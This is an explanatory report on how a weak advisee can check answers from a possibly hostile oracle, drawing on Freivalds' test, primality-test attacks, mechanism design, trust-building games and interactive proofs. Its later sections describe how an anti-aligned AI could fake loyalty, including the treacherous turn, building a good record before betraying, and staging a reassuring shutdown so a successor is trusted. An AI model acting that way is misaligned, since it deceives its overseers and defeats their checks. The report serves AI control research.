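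The advisee can avoid most of these false rejections by requiring a high score instead of a perfect one. Suppose good answers pass each round 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 50 per cent of the time. An advisee that runs 20 rounds and accepts any answer with at least 15 passes will accept about 99 per cent of good answers and about 2 per cent of bad ones.

Repeating the check works only if the rounds are independent for the specific answer being tested. A reviewer who misses a flaw because she has never heard of that kind will miss it again on the tenth reading. A figure such as "one bad answer in a hundred passes" could describe either of two situations. If every bad answer has a 1 per cent chance of passing each time, a second round cuts this to 1 in 10,000. If 1 per cent of bad answers always pass and the rest always fail, repetition achieves nothing, and a hostile oracle will offer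 an answer that always passes. To rule this out, the check must use random choices that the advisee makes after the oracle has answered and that the oracle can't predict.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check of this kind that tests whether two matrices, which are tables of numbers, have been multiplied correctly. To multiply a matrix by a column of numbers, one multiplies each row by the column entry by entry and adds up the results for that row. To multiply two matrices, one multiplies the first by each column of the second.

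Suppose an advisee has two $n \times n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$, and an oracle claims that their product is $C$. One round of the test has four steps.

1. The advisee tosses a coin $n$ times and writes down a column $r$ of 0s and 1s.
2. It multiplies $B$ by $r$, and then $A$ by the result, which gives $A(Br)$.
3. It multiplies $C$ by $r$.
4. It accepts if the two resulting columns are identical and rejects if they differ anywhere.

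Each round takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is 3 million compared with a billion.

For a small example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the oracle gives 13 in place of 12. If the coins give $r = (0, 1)$, the advisee gets $(6, 12)$ from $A$ and $B$ but $(6, 13)$ from $C$, and rejects. If they give $(1, 0)$, both results are $(4, 10)$ and the error passes. It also passes for $(0, 0)$ and fails for $(1, 1)$, so the chance of catching it is one half.

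No wrong answer can do better than this. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has a non-zero entry $d_{ij}$ in some row $i$ and column $j$. The answer passes only if $Dr$ is zero in every row, and for row $i$ this requires

$$d_{ij}r_j + \sum_{k\neq j} d_{ik}r_k = 0.$$

For any outcome of the other coin flips, at most one of the two possible values of $r_j$ satisfies this equation. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most $1/2$. If each round uses fresh coin flips, it passes ten rounds with probability at most $1/1{,}024$. A correct product always passes, so extra rounds cause no false rejections. The proof makes no assumption about how the oracle chose its error, so the bound holds even for an oracle far more intelligent than the advisee.

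An advisee can get a much smaller chance of error from a single round by drawing the entries of $r$ from a larger set than 0 and 1. *Maverick* (2026), a proposal for delegating part of a language model's calculations, uses a finite field, which is a number system with finitely many elements where the usual rules of arithmetic hold. A wrong product then passes with probability at most one divided by the number of elements. Lecture slides from Georgetown University give a version that needs only one random number, $x$, and fills $r$ with its powers $1, x, x^2$ and so on. In any row that contains an error, the difference between the true and claimed results is a non-zero polynomial in $x$ of degree at most $n$. Such a polynomial is zero for at most $n$ values of $x$, so in a large enough field the error almost never passes.

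The test is useful only because multiplying two matrices takes much more work than multiplying a matrix by a column. *Maverick* points out that it saves nothing when the task is itself to multiply a matrix by a column, since the check then takes about as much work as the calculation. The advisee also needs the matrices. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, explains that an auditor can't run the test on secret model weights with only the company's published cryptographic commitment to them. The auditor needs the weights themselves or some further proof.

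### What happens when the oracle can predict the test

*Seal, Then Sample* states the error bound for a fixed incorrect product. The bound can fail if the oracle knows $r$ before it answers, because it can then fit the error to the test. Suppose the advisee always uses a column of 1s, which amounts to comparing row totals. In the small example, the oracle could replace the bottom row, 10 and 12, with 11 and 11, and this would pass however often the advisee repeated the test. Using ten different columns helps little if the oracle knows them in advance. If $n$ is greater than 10, the oracle can always find a change to a row that passes all ten tests, because ten equations can't determine more than ten unknowns.

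The test gets weaker as the columns used in it become more predictable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who checks a language model's matrix product over several rounds of dialogue. If the person uses a fresh random column in each round, a wrong product has at most a $1/2$ chance of passing that round, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. If each round has a 50 per cent chance of using a column from the dialogue instead, the bound rises to $3/4$. After ten rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product could be nearly 6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for fresh columns.

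Cryptographic software has had this problem in practice. Many encryption methods need large prime numbers, and a program that receives such a number from someone else has to test whether it is prime. The widely used Miller–Rabin test picks a number called a base and checks an arithmetic condition that every prime satisfies. A composite (non-prime) number satisfies the condition for at most about a quarter of the possible bases, so the probability that it passes with $t$ random bases is at most $(1/4)^t$.

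Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, built composite numbers to fool the primality tests in a range of software libraries. OpenSSL's documentation gave a failure rate below $2^{-80}$, or about one in $10^{24}$, but their numbers passed its default test one time in sixteen. The documented rate was for random numbers, where a few rounds are enough because most composites fail for nearly all bases. A malicious supplier can choose one of the rare composites that pass for a quarter of the bases, and the test would need 40 rounds to achieve the documented failure rate against those.

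Other libraries had weaknesses that extra rounds couldn't necessarily fix. GNU GMP chose its bases in a way that depended only on the number under test, so an attacker could predict them. Albrecht and colleagues built a composite that always passed up to 15 rounds, the minimum that GMP recommended. Four libraries drew their bases from a fixed list of primes, and the team built composites that passed their tests regardless of the number of rounds. Several developers changed their tests after hearing of the results.

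Albrecht and colleagues recommend a different test, Baillie–PSW, which combines one Miller–Rabin round with a second kind of test. No known composite passes it, but nobody has proved that none exists. The test may be good enough against human attackers, but it gives weaker protection against an oracle that is much better at mathematics than everyone who has looked for a counterexample. By contrast, a theorem limits the chance that a composite passes forty Miller–Rabin rounds with random bases.

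The paper also warns about programs that silently reject a bad number and wait for another. An attacker with a 1 in 16 chance of success on each attempt has a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one false prime through in 50 attempts. An advisee that rejects an answer and asks again gives a hostile oracle the same opportunity, so the risk of a false acceptance rises with each new answer it checks. Repeating the check on the same answer lowers that risk.

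### Can an imperfect test deter lying?

The checks above filter answers after the oracle has given them. Economists have studied whether the prospect of a test can lead a speaker to be honest in the first place. This work belongs to mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for people who have private information and their own aims.

In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) consider a principal who must make a decision about an agent. The agent has a private type, such as being a student or not. He states his type, and the principal then chooses a pass–fail test. For example, an agent who says he is a student might have to produce a student card. Each type has a known probability of passing each test. The agent sees the test and privately decides whether to try. The principal sees only whether he passed, and then follows rules she committed to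 in advance.

The agent can always fail on purpose, just as a good pianist can play badly, so a failure doesn't prove inability. A pass is better evidence of ability, because a bad pianist can't play well. The principal can therefore reserve a reward for agents who pass a test, but not for those who are unable to pass, because agents who could pass would fail deliberately to get it.

Ball and Kattwinkel call one test more discerning than another for a given type if that type does better on it relative to everyone else. Suppose students pass test A 90 per cent of the time and others pass it 30 per cent of the time, while the figures for test B are 60 and 25 per cent. The principal can replace B with A by accepting only two-thirds of passes on A, chosen at random. Students then succeed 60 per cent of the time, as with B, but others succeed only 20 per cent of the time. If every type has a test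 that is more discerning for it than all the alternatives, the principal loses nothing by always giving that test to anyone who claims to be that type. A test is certainly the most discerning for a type if it is the one that honest claimants are most likely to pass and every kind of impostor is most likely to fail.

Sometimes no single test is best. Suppose students pass test C 50 per cent of the time and impostors pass it 5 per cent of the time. Neither A nor C can always replace the other. By the acceptance rule above, with equal numbers of students and impostors, A is better if wrongly accepting someone does as much harm as rightly accepting someone does good, and C is better if the harm is five times the good.

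Choosing the test at random can also help. In one of Ball and Kattwinkel's examples, the principal wants to give a high-quality good to one type of agent and a low-quality good to two others. Each of those two types can pass only one of the two available tests. After an agent claims to deserve the better good, the principal tosses a coin to choose the test, and gives him nothing if he fails. A liar then gets the better good at most half the time, so lying gains him nothing if the low-quality good is worth at least half as much. As with Freivalds' test, this works only because the coin toss comes after the claim.

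Whether a test deters lying depends on how often it catches a liar and how much he loses when caught. Suppose honesty is worth 10 to the agent, an undetected lie is worth 100, and a detected lie is worth nothing. He will be honest if a lie has less than a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the principal can also fine him 100 when the test catches him, he will be honest if that chance is below 55 per cent.

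Unlimited fines would make almost any test effective, and Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012) allow such punishments in *Mechanism Design*. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) studies how large the fines have to be for a test with a given error rate, and how few people the principal has to check. In Ball and Kattwinkel's applications, the agent can walk away at any time, so the worst punishment is to be left with nothing, but imperfect tests still help the principal. A seller who can only roughly verify how much a buyer values a product can charge high-value buyers more. They pay the higher price because they might lose the purchase if they claimed to be low-value buyers.

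This kind of deterrence works only on a speaker with something to lose, and an anti-aligned oracle has nothing to lose in a one-off decision. It is no worse off if its bad answer fails the check than if it had stayed silent, and it gets what it wants if the answer passes, so it will offer a bad answer whenever the chance of a false acceptance is above zero. The advisee can't deter it by threatening a punishment either. Because their aims are exactly opposed, anything that made the oracle worse off would make the advisee better off, so the advisee would have reason to do it whether or not the oracle gave a bad answer. An oracle whose aims merely differ from the advisee's could be easier to deter, because there may be something it wants that the advisee can withhold without losing too much.

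## Whether good advice can earn an oracle trust

Threats can't make an anti-aligned oracle honest, but an aligned oracle may be able to show that it is aligned. An advisee that can't judge advice beforehand often finds out afterwards whether it was good. But a record of good advice is a reason to trust the next answer only if an anti-aligned oracle would have been unwilling to build the same record.

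### Separating and pooling equilibria

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. Miller and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium for an advisee that doesn't know whether its oracle is aligned or anti-aligned. In a separating equilibrium, the two types of oracle behave differently, so the advisee can work out which it has. In a pooling equilibrium, they behave alike, so the advisee learns nothing about which it has.

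The paper illustrates this with the perhaps apocryphal story of Scaevola, a Roman who tried to assassinate the king of an army besieging Rome in 508 BC. When captured, he warned the king that more assassins would come, but the king had good reason to doubt that many Romans would accept near-certain death. Scaevola then held his right hand in a fire until it burned off, showing no sign of pain. The king released him and offered peace. Burning his hand was more convincing than the threat alone, which anyone could have made, because few people without his resolve could have done it.

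To earn trust, an aligned oracle likewise has to give advice that an anti-aligned oracle would not or could not give. Both kinds know the same things and can send the same messages, so the aligned oracle has to rely mainly on advice that an anti-aligned one would be unwilling to give. The anti-aligned oracle wants a pooling equilibrium or, preferably, what Miller and colleagues call a false separating equilibrium, in which the advisee wrongly concludes that the oracle is aligned. Strictly speaking, this can't be an equilibrium if the advisee understands the anti-aligned oracle's strategy, because it requires the advisee to underestimate how much such an oracle would sacrifice to gain its trust.

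### The two-door game

Miller and colleagues describe a simple game in which good advice does prove loyalty. The advisee must open two of many doors and keeps whatever is behind them. The oracle knows what is behind each door and suggests one before each choice. Suppose there are 20 doors, with a great prize worth 10 behind one, a small prize worth 2 behind another, and nothing behind the rest.

In the separating equilibrium, an aligned oracle first names the door with the great prize. The advisee opens it, trusts the second suggestion too, and ends up with 12. An anti-aligned oracle first names an empty door. The advisee then ignores its second suggestion and opens one of the other 19 doors at random, for an average of 12/19, or about 0.63.

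A hostile oracle will never reveal the great prize, even to win the advisee's trust. Doing so would give the advisee 10, and the most the oracle could then do with that trust is keep the advisee from the small prize. For the oracle, this is much worse than leaving the advisee with 0.63. An advisee that finds the great prize can therefore be sure that its oracle is aligned.

The advisee has to follow the first suggestion before it has this proof. With $N$ doors, an advisee that ignores the oracle and opens two at random gets $24/N$ on average, so following the first suggestion is better if

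$$12p + (1-p)\frac{12}{N-1} > \frac{24}{N}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p > \frac{1}{N}.$$

With 20 doors, a 5 per cent chance of alignment is enough, the same threshold as in the game with one prize and one choice.

### Adding a trap

In a second version of the game, one of the other doors hides a trap. It goes off only if the advisee opens that door second, and it does far more harm than the great prize does good. Suppose the harm is 100 and the advisee may stop after one door, which the original rules don't allow.

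The hostile oracle now has a reason to give away the great prize. An advisee who then trusts the oracle and opens the trapped door ends up with $10 - 100 = -90$. If the oracle names an empty door first, the advisee recognizes the oracle as hostile, stops, and ends up with 0. A hostile oracle would copy anything an aligned oracle could do to earn trust for its second suggestion.

When both kinds of oracle name the great prize, finding it tells the advisee nothing, and the probability that the oracle is aligned is still $p$. The second suggestion leads either to the small prize or to the trap, so it is worth following only if

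$$2p - 100(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{100}{102} \approx 0.98.$$

If the advisee had to open a second door anyway, it would lose about 5 on average by choosing one at random, and the threshold would fall to about 0.93.

Below the threshold, the hostile oracle can't give the prize away every time. Suppose $p = 0.5$. If both kinds of oracle always named the great prize, the advisee would take it and stop, and the hostile oracle would have given away 10 and gained nothing in return. But if the hostile oracle never named it, the advisee would treat being told about the prize as proof of loyalty and follow the second suggestion, so the hostile oracle would do better by naming it.

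In equilibrium, the hostile oracle and the advisee must both be unpredictable. The hostile oracle names the great prize 2 per cent of the time, and an advisee that finds the prize follows the second suggestion 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, the hostile oracle does equally well whether or not it gives the prize away. Finding the prize raises the advisee's confidence that the oracle is aligned from 50 to 98 per cent, but even then the advisee gains nothing on average by following the second suggestion.

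### What a good record proves

More generally, let $C$ be how much a good answer adds to the advisee's result, and let $T$ be how much more harm the advisee's trust would let a hostile oracle do later. A hostile oracle gains by imitating an aligned one only if $T > C$. Good answers that the advisee has checked are therefore strong evidence of loyalty only if a hostile oracle would lose more by giving them than it would gain from the resulting trust. In the game without a trap, $C$ is 10 and $T$ is about 0.63. With the trap, $T$ rises to 100. If the trap had taken only 8 from the advisee, the hostile oracle would not have had enough reason to let the advisee have the great prize.

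Questions to which the advisee already knows the answers are therefore a poor test of loyalty. A hostile oracle loses nothing by answering them correctly, because the advisee learns nothing new from the answers. They test the oracle's competence, but they provide some evidence of its loyalty only if the oracle can't tell them from questions that matter.

A long record of useful answers is better evidence of trustworthiness than a short one, because a hostile oracle would have had to help the advisee more to build it. A hundred answers worth 10 each give the advisee a benefit of 1,000. A hostile oracle would not give that much help for the chance to mislead the advisee about a decision where the advisee could lose 900, but it might if the advisee could lose 10,000.

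Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to oracles. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In his models, people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and he describes when they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

Later papers study relationships that start with small stakes. In *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, Kreps (2018) imagines Alice repeatedly deciding whether to trust Bob, who may or may not prefer to treat her well. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) find in *Starting small to communicate* that the stakes increase over time if the potential conflict of interest is large, although in their model the listener has the private information about that conflict.

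Starting with small stakes can protect an advisee from a hostile oracle. Suppose a good answer gains the advisee the amount at stake, a bad one loses it the same amount, and the advisee stops listening after the first bad answer. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the oracle gives three good answers and then a bad one, the advisee gains 7 and loses 8. The net harm is 1, and it would be the same whichever answer was the first bad one. If the stakes triple each time instead, the advisee gains 13 from three good answers and loses 27 from the bad one, for a net harm of 14. An advisee that never more than doubles the stakes can't lose more than its first stake overall.

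If the first decision is worth 1, it would take twenty doublings to reach one worth about a million. The advisee must keep to this schedule even if the early answers are excellent, because a hostile oracle that expected the advisee to skip ahead would wait until then to do harm. The advisee also has to know how much damage each answer could do and find out whether the last one was good before asking again. A hostile oracle could get around the limit if the damage took years to appear, or if individually harmless answers were dangerous in combination.

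### The treacherous turn

The trap game is a small version of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, he imagines researchers testing an advanced AI in a closed environment. For years, smarter systems have caused fewer accidents, and this one behaves better as its intelligence increases. The researchers release it, with disastrous results. An AI with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, and it turns on people without warning once it is strong enough to succeed.

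Such an AI gives up very little by behaving well during testing and gains a great deal from being released, so the researchers would expect the same test results from a friendly system and a hostile one. An oracle confined to answering questions is in a weaker position than the AI in this story, because it can betray its advisee only when asked a question whose wrong answer would do enough damage. The advisee can delay that moment by asking only low-stakes questions, but it then loses the oracle's help with the decisions that matter most.

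Bostrom describes a case that the door games leave out. An AI might malfunction on purpose in some reassuring way and let its makers shut it down, so that they would put more trust in a successor with similar goals. The successor would benefit from that trust, so an advisee that counted only what its present oracle could gain would underestimate $T$.

In the other variant, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do this is to be useful and pleasant. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. No test of honesty could have exposed a hostile plan before then, because the AI didn't have one. The door games assume that an oracle is aligned or anti-aligned from the start and stays that way.

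Miller and colleagues suggest that their proposed experiments might let researchers observe something like a treacherous turn on a small scale.

### When the listener can check one claim

So far the advisee has learned whether advice was good only by acting on it. Economists have also studied listeners who can check part of what a speaker tells them before deciding. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a speaker who wants the listener to accept a request whether or not it is justified. Whether it is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check only one. For example, an employer may want to hire a worker only if his average performance in two earlier jobs was high enough, but have time to interview only one of his former employers.

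Suppose the worker's score on each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire him if the two scores add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he tells her, she does best by checking one job and hiring him if its score is at least 1/2. She then makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If she lets him choose which job she checks and hires him if its score is at least 2/3, she is wrong only a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better, even though every worker will try to get hired.

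The employer can't avoid some mistakes. Suppose each performance was either good or bad, and she wants only workers who were good in both jobs. When a worker claims that he was, she can refuse him, which is a mistake if he is telling the truth. Or she can check one job, in which case a worker who was good only in that job can get hired by making the same claim. Her chances of error for three types of worker (good in both jobs, only in the first, only in the second) therefore add up to at least 1, which Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. If all four combinations of good and bad are equally likely, she will be wrong at least a quarter of the time, whatever rule she uses.

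Random checks can still limit the damage. If the employer tosses a coin to decide which job to check, anyone who lies about his record has at least a 1/2 chance of being caught. Let $\delta$ be the proportion of justified requests. Refusing everyone gives an error rate of $\delta$, and the coin toss gives at most $(1-\delta)/2$. With two facts and one check, the best rule therefore has an error rate of at most 1/3, since the smaller of these two values is never higher than that.

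Glazer and Rubinstein show that the listener doesn't have to commit to the best rule in advance, because it can be part of an equilibrium in which she still wants to follow it after hearing the speaker. In *Checking Cheap Talk*, Ball and Gao (2025) assume the listener can't commit and ask when talk benefits the speaker. If a seller always wants a sale and the buyer can't check anything, talk can't affect the purchase, because every seller would use whatever message sold best. If the buyer can check one feature, the seller's message can influence which one she checks.

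Suppose a product has three features, each good with a probability of one half. Each good feature is worth 1 to the buyer, and the product costs 1.2. If the buyer checks a random feature and buys only if it is good, he buys half the time and gains 0.4 on average. In one of the equilibria that Ball and Gao describe, the seller points to the best feature, and the buyer checks it and buys only if it is good. He then buys 87.5 per cent of the time and gains 0.45 on average. A good result is now weaker evidence about the rest of the product, but he misses fewer products worth buying. At a price above about 1.33, this equilibrium disappears, because he would do better by checking a feature the seller didn't recommend.

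When the check is unreliable, listening to the speaker doesn't always help. In *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, Silva (2024) finds that whether it helps depends on the statistical relationship between the check's result and what the speaker knows.

### Learning everything from one test

A single check can sometimes reveal everything. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) imagine a programmer who wants an employer to think that the total of his mathematical and coding skills is as high as possible. The employer can test only one of them. If she picks which skill to test, she learns nothing about the other, but if he picks, she also learns that the other is no higher than the one tested.

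She can learn both exactly by letting him choose the probability of each test. She asks him to set the probability of the mathematics test equal to mathematics' share of his total skill. Suppose his skills are 6 in mathematics and 2 in coding. He should then ask for the mathematics test with probability 3/4. If he gets that test, it shows 6, and she infers that his total is 8 and his coding skill is 2. If he gets the coding test instead, it shows 2, and she again infers a total of 8.

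Suppose he pretends to be equally good at both and asks for equal probabilities. Half the time she tests his mathematics, sees a 6 and infers a total of 12. The other half, she tests his coding, sees a 2 and infers a total of 4. The average is still 8, so he gains nothing by lying. A risk-averse candidate would strictly prefer to tell the truth, because lying only makes the result less certain.

Whether this method works depends on how the two skills combine. Carroll and Egorov prove that one test can reveal everything if the skills are substitutes, meaning that being good at one makes the other less valuable, or if their values simply add up. One test can't do this if the skills are strict complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Suppose the candidate's reward depends on his weaker skill. Someone good only at coding will claim to be good at both unless the employer always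 tests mathematics, and someone good only at mathematics will do the same unless she always tests coding, but she can't always test both if she has only one test. Many of an oracle's answers raise the same problem. For example, a bridge design is safe only if all its critical parts hold, so testing one part can't show that the whole design is safe.

### Whether these results apply to an oracle

All these models depend on what the speaker wants. Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker wants the listener to accept, whatever the truth. This describes a hostile oracle that has chosen a bad answer, and also an aligned one that has chosen a good answer. But a worker can't change his past performance, while an oracle chooses the answer it defends. It can put a single flaw in a design with a hundred parts, and an advisee that checks one part at random will miss the flaw 99 per cent of the time.

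Carroll and Egorov's speaker wants the listener to think as highly of him as possible. Their main results assume that his reward depends only on what she ends up believing. They extend the results to some cases where his true type also matters, provided that nobody gains more by posing as another type than both types would get by telling the truth. A speaker who simply dislikes lying meets this condition.

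An anti-aligned oracle may not, because it gains when the advisee is wrong in either direction. If the programmer wanted the employer to misjudge him, he could ask for equal probabilities without losing anything. Her estimate would then always be 4 too high or 4 too low, though right on average.

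## Proof systems for an untrusted adviser

The economists' results depend on what the adviser wants. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, have looked for guarantees that hold whatever the adviser wants. In their version, a weak computer takes advice from a much stronger machine that may lie. They ask which problems the two can solve together if the weak computer must never accept a wrong answer, or may do so only with a tiny probability.

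### Programs that bad advice can only slow down

In 1985, Uwe Schöning defined a kind of program that takes advice without depending on it. *Relativized Helping Operators* (Cintioli, 2005) describes the situation Schöning had in mind, in which a machine works on a problem with help from a human operator, who answers its questions from knowledge, experience or intuition. Good answers should speed the machine up, but it should still get the right result if the operator is wrong.

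In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box with a fixed answer to every question. Schöning considered programs that solve a yes-or-no problem and can put questions to such a black box. A program is robust, in Schöning's term, if it always finishes and its output is the same whichever black box it uses. A black box is a helper if the program runs in polynomial time with it, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length.

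A hostile black box can therefore never cause an error. At worst, it wastes the time the program spends questioning it, and the program must then do the work it would have done alone.

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 has a prime factor below 90. The program asks the black box for a list of prime factors, one binary digit at a time. If it gets 83 and 97, it checks that both are prime and that their product is 8,051, then answers yes. If the question were about factors below 80, the same list would justify answering no, because a number has only one prime factorization. If the list fails the check, the program ignores it and tries every possible factor.

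This works because yes and no answers both have a certificate, meaning extra information that makes them quick to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time check accepts some polynomial-length certificate when the answer is yes and accepts none when the answer is no. The class coNP is defined the same way, with yes and no exchanged. The factor problem is in both classes, and their intersection is written NP∩coNP.

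Schöning proved that robust programs with helpers can solve exactly the problems in NP∩coNP. Like the factoring program, a program for any problem in this class can ask for a certificate, check it, and fall back on exhaustive search if the check fails.

For the converse, suppose a robust program finishes within $n^3$ steps on inputs of length $n$ when it has a particular helper. A list of the helper's answers from one run is a certificate, because anyone can rerun the program for $n^3$ steps with those answers and see what it concludes. A forged list might prevent the program from finishing in time, but it can't make the program finish with the wrong answer as long as it never answers the same question in two ways. Some black box would have given exactly those answers, and the program is right with every black box. Cintioli and Silvestri (1997), in *Revisiting a result of Ko*, use the same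 technique of running a program on guessed answers in a related proof.

They describe the problems in NP∩coNP that computers can't already solve quickly as a narrow and little-known group. This led Ker-I Ko to study one-sided help in 1987, where the output must still always be correct but the program needs to be fast only when the answer is yes. Ko proved that this extends the class to all of NP. The argument is the same, except that only the yes answers need certificates.

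For many problems in NP, nobody knows a short certificate that the answer is no. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. A correct colouring proves that they are, but if the oracle doesn't supply one, the advisee can't tell whether none exists or the oracle is refusing to help. For a map with 100 regions, an exhaustive search could require checking up to $3^{100}$ colourings, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. In practice the advisee would give up and use its default, so a hostile oracle could withhold the benefit but do little harm.

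A helper must be able to do more than answer the original question. Cintioli notes that helpers from NP∩coNP may not be able to help with every problem in that class, though researchers have proved this only for hypothetical settings in which every machine can also consult an extra black box. An answer can have many certificates, and finding one may be harder than knowing whether the answer is yes. Cintioli and Silvestri show that this difficulty disappears when every answer has exactly one certificate, because asking for the certificate's next digit is then a question of the same kind as the original.

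### Proof by conversation

In *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, Arvind, Kobler and Schuler call robust programs a forerunner of interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. They exchange several messages, and the verifier can toss coins. In this report, the prover is the oracle and the verifier is the advisee.

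*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the usual two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true statement. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get the verifier to accept a false statement with probability greater than some small number $\delta$.

As with simpler checks, completeness determines how much good an aligned oracle can do, and soundness limits the harm from an anti-aligned one. If a false statement is accepted with probability at most $\delta$, and accepting it would cause a loss of $L$, the expected loss is at most $\delta L$ plus the loss from the conversation itself. Suppose an explosion at the chemical plant would be a loss of 1,000,000, and each round of a protocol halves the chance of a false acceptance. Forty rounds then bring the expected loss from accepting a false statement below one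 millionth.

A protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson shows how to prove through conversation that two graphs are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is a short certificate that they are isomorphic, but nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair that isn't.

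Suppose an oracle claims that graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$ are not isomorphic. One round has four steps.

1. The advisee secretly tosses a coin to choose $G_0$ or $G_1$.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, $H$, to the oracle.
3. The oracle states which graph $H$ came from.
4. The advisee accepts the round if the oracle is right and otherwise rejects the claim.

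For example, let $G_0$ be the path 1–2–3–4, and let $G_1$ be the star joining point 1 to points 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the coin selects the path, and random relabelling gives $H$ as 3–1–4–2. The oracle sees that no point in $H$ has three lines, so $H$ must have come from the path. It can always tell which graph the coin selected, because relabelling never turns a path into a star.

Now suppose the claim is false, and $G_1$ is really the path 2–4–1–3. The advisee sends the same $H$ as before, but it could have come from either graph. There are 12 ways to label a path of four points, and randomly relabelling either graph produces each with equal probability. However powerful the oracle is, it can only guess, so it passes one round half the time and ten rounds about once in 1,024 attempts.

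The advisee never has to compare the two graphs itself. It could easily do so with four points, but nobody knows a method that always works in polynomial time for large graphs.

### What the coin tosses contribute

If the verifier used no randomness, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand. The transcript would then be an ordinary certificate, so interactive proofs without randomness work only for problems in NP.

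The graph protocol also depends on secrecy. If the oracle could see the coin, it would name the right graph every time, even when the two were isomorphic. However, Arvind and colleagues explain that any interactive proof can be converted into one that needs no secrecy. In the converted proof, the prover sees all the random choices as the verifier makes them, and only a constant number of rounds is added.

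For graphs, the public version relies on counting pairs, each made up of a labelled copy of a graph and a relabelling that leaves that copy unchanged. The path has 12 copies with 2 such relabellings each, and the star has 4 copies with 6 each, so both graphs give 24 pairs. Two non-isomorphic graphs of this size therefore have 48 pairs between them, while two isomorphic graphs share the same 24.

The advisee announces a random rule that sorts all possible pairs into 96 boxes, names one box, and asks the oracle for a pair that belongs in it. The oracle must also show how to relabel $G_0$ or $G_1$ to get the graph in the pair. It can succeed about 40 per cent of the time if there are 48 pairs and only about 22 per cent of the time if there are 24. With enough repetitions, the advisee can tell which case holds. Seeing the random rule doesn't help the oracle cheat, because it can't create more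 pairs. Like Freivalds' test of a matrix product, this test depends on the oracle being unable to predict the random choices before it makes its claim.

### What interactive proofs can reach

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs cover exactly PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This result is known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes everything in NP and coNP, and probably much more.

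The technique behind the theorem turns logical statements into polynomials. Suppose the question is how many of the four ways to set $x$ and $y$ to 0 or 1 make "$x$ or $y$" true. The answer is 3. The polynomial

$$f(x,y) = x + y - xy$$

is 1 when "$x$ or $y$" is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is the sum of $f$ over the four settings. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that this sum is 4.

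The verifier asks the prover to sum $f$ over the two values of $y$ and send the result as a formula in $x$. The correct formula is $f(x,0)+f(x,1) = x+1$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its false claim that the total is 4, the prover has to send a formula whose values add up to 4, such as $2x+1$. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, doing all arithmetic modulo 101. If it picks 5, the prover's formula gives 11, but the verifier computes $f(5,0)+f(5,1) = 6$ and rejects the claim.

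The two formulas agree only at $x=0$, so the verifier had a 1 in 101 chance of missing the lie. With 100 variables, the verifier removes one variable per round in the same way, and at the end it computes only one value of $f$ instead of adding up about $10^{30}$.

Perfect play in many board games is also in PSPACE. If a version of chess on a large board has a suitable limit on the number of moves, a prover could convince a verifier that a suggested move wins, even if the verifier doesn't understand the move. In principle this solves the problem of the aligned chess oracle whose best advice looks absurd, although the oracle might need an impossible amount of computation to produce the proof.

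### Letting only the verdict out

A message that helps prove a true statement could still be dangerous to read. The online essay *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes that nobody outside the system should see the prover's messages. It covers how people could use an untrusted AI for a "pivotal act", which prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

In the simpler version, which the essay calls an NP-oracle, people give the AI a precisely stated theorem. The AI sends its proof to an automatic checker, which outputs one bit indicating whether the proof is valid and then deletes the proof. The essay advises against reading the proof because a theorem can have many proofs, and the AI would choose which one people saw.

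An IP-oracle replaces the certificate with an interactive proof. The AI exchanges messages only with the verifier program, and only the verdict leaves the box. An IP-oracle can handle far more questions than an NP-oracle. It also lets the AI prove that an answer is no, because swapping the yes and no answers of a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem. With an NP-oracle, a refusal to answer looks the same as a no.

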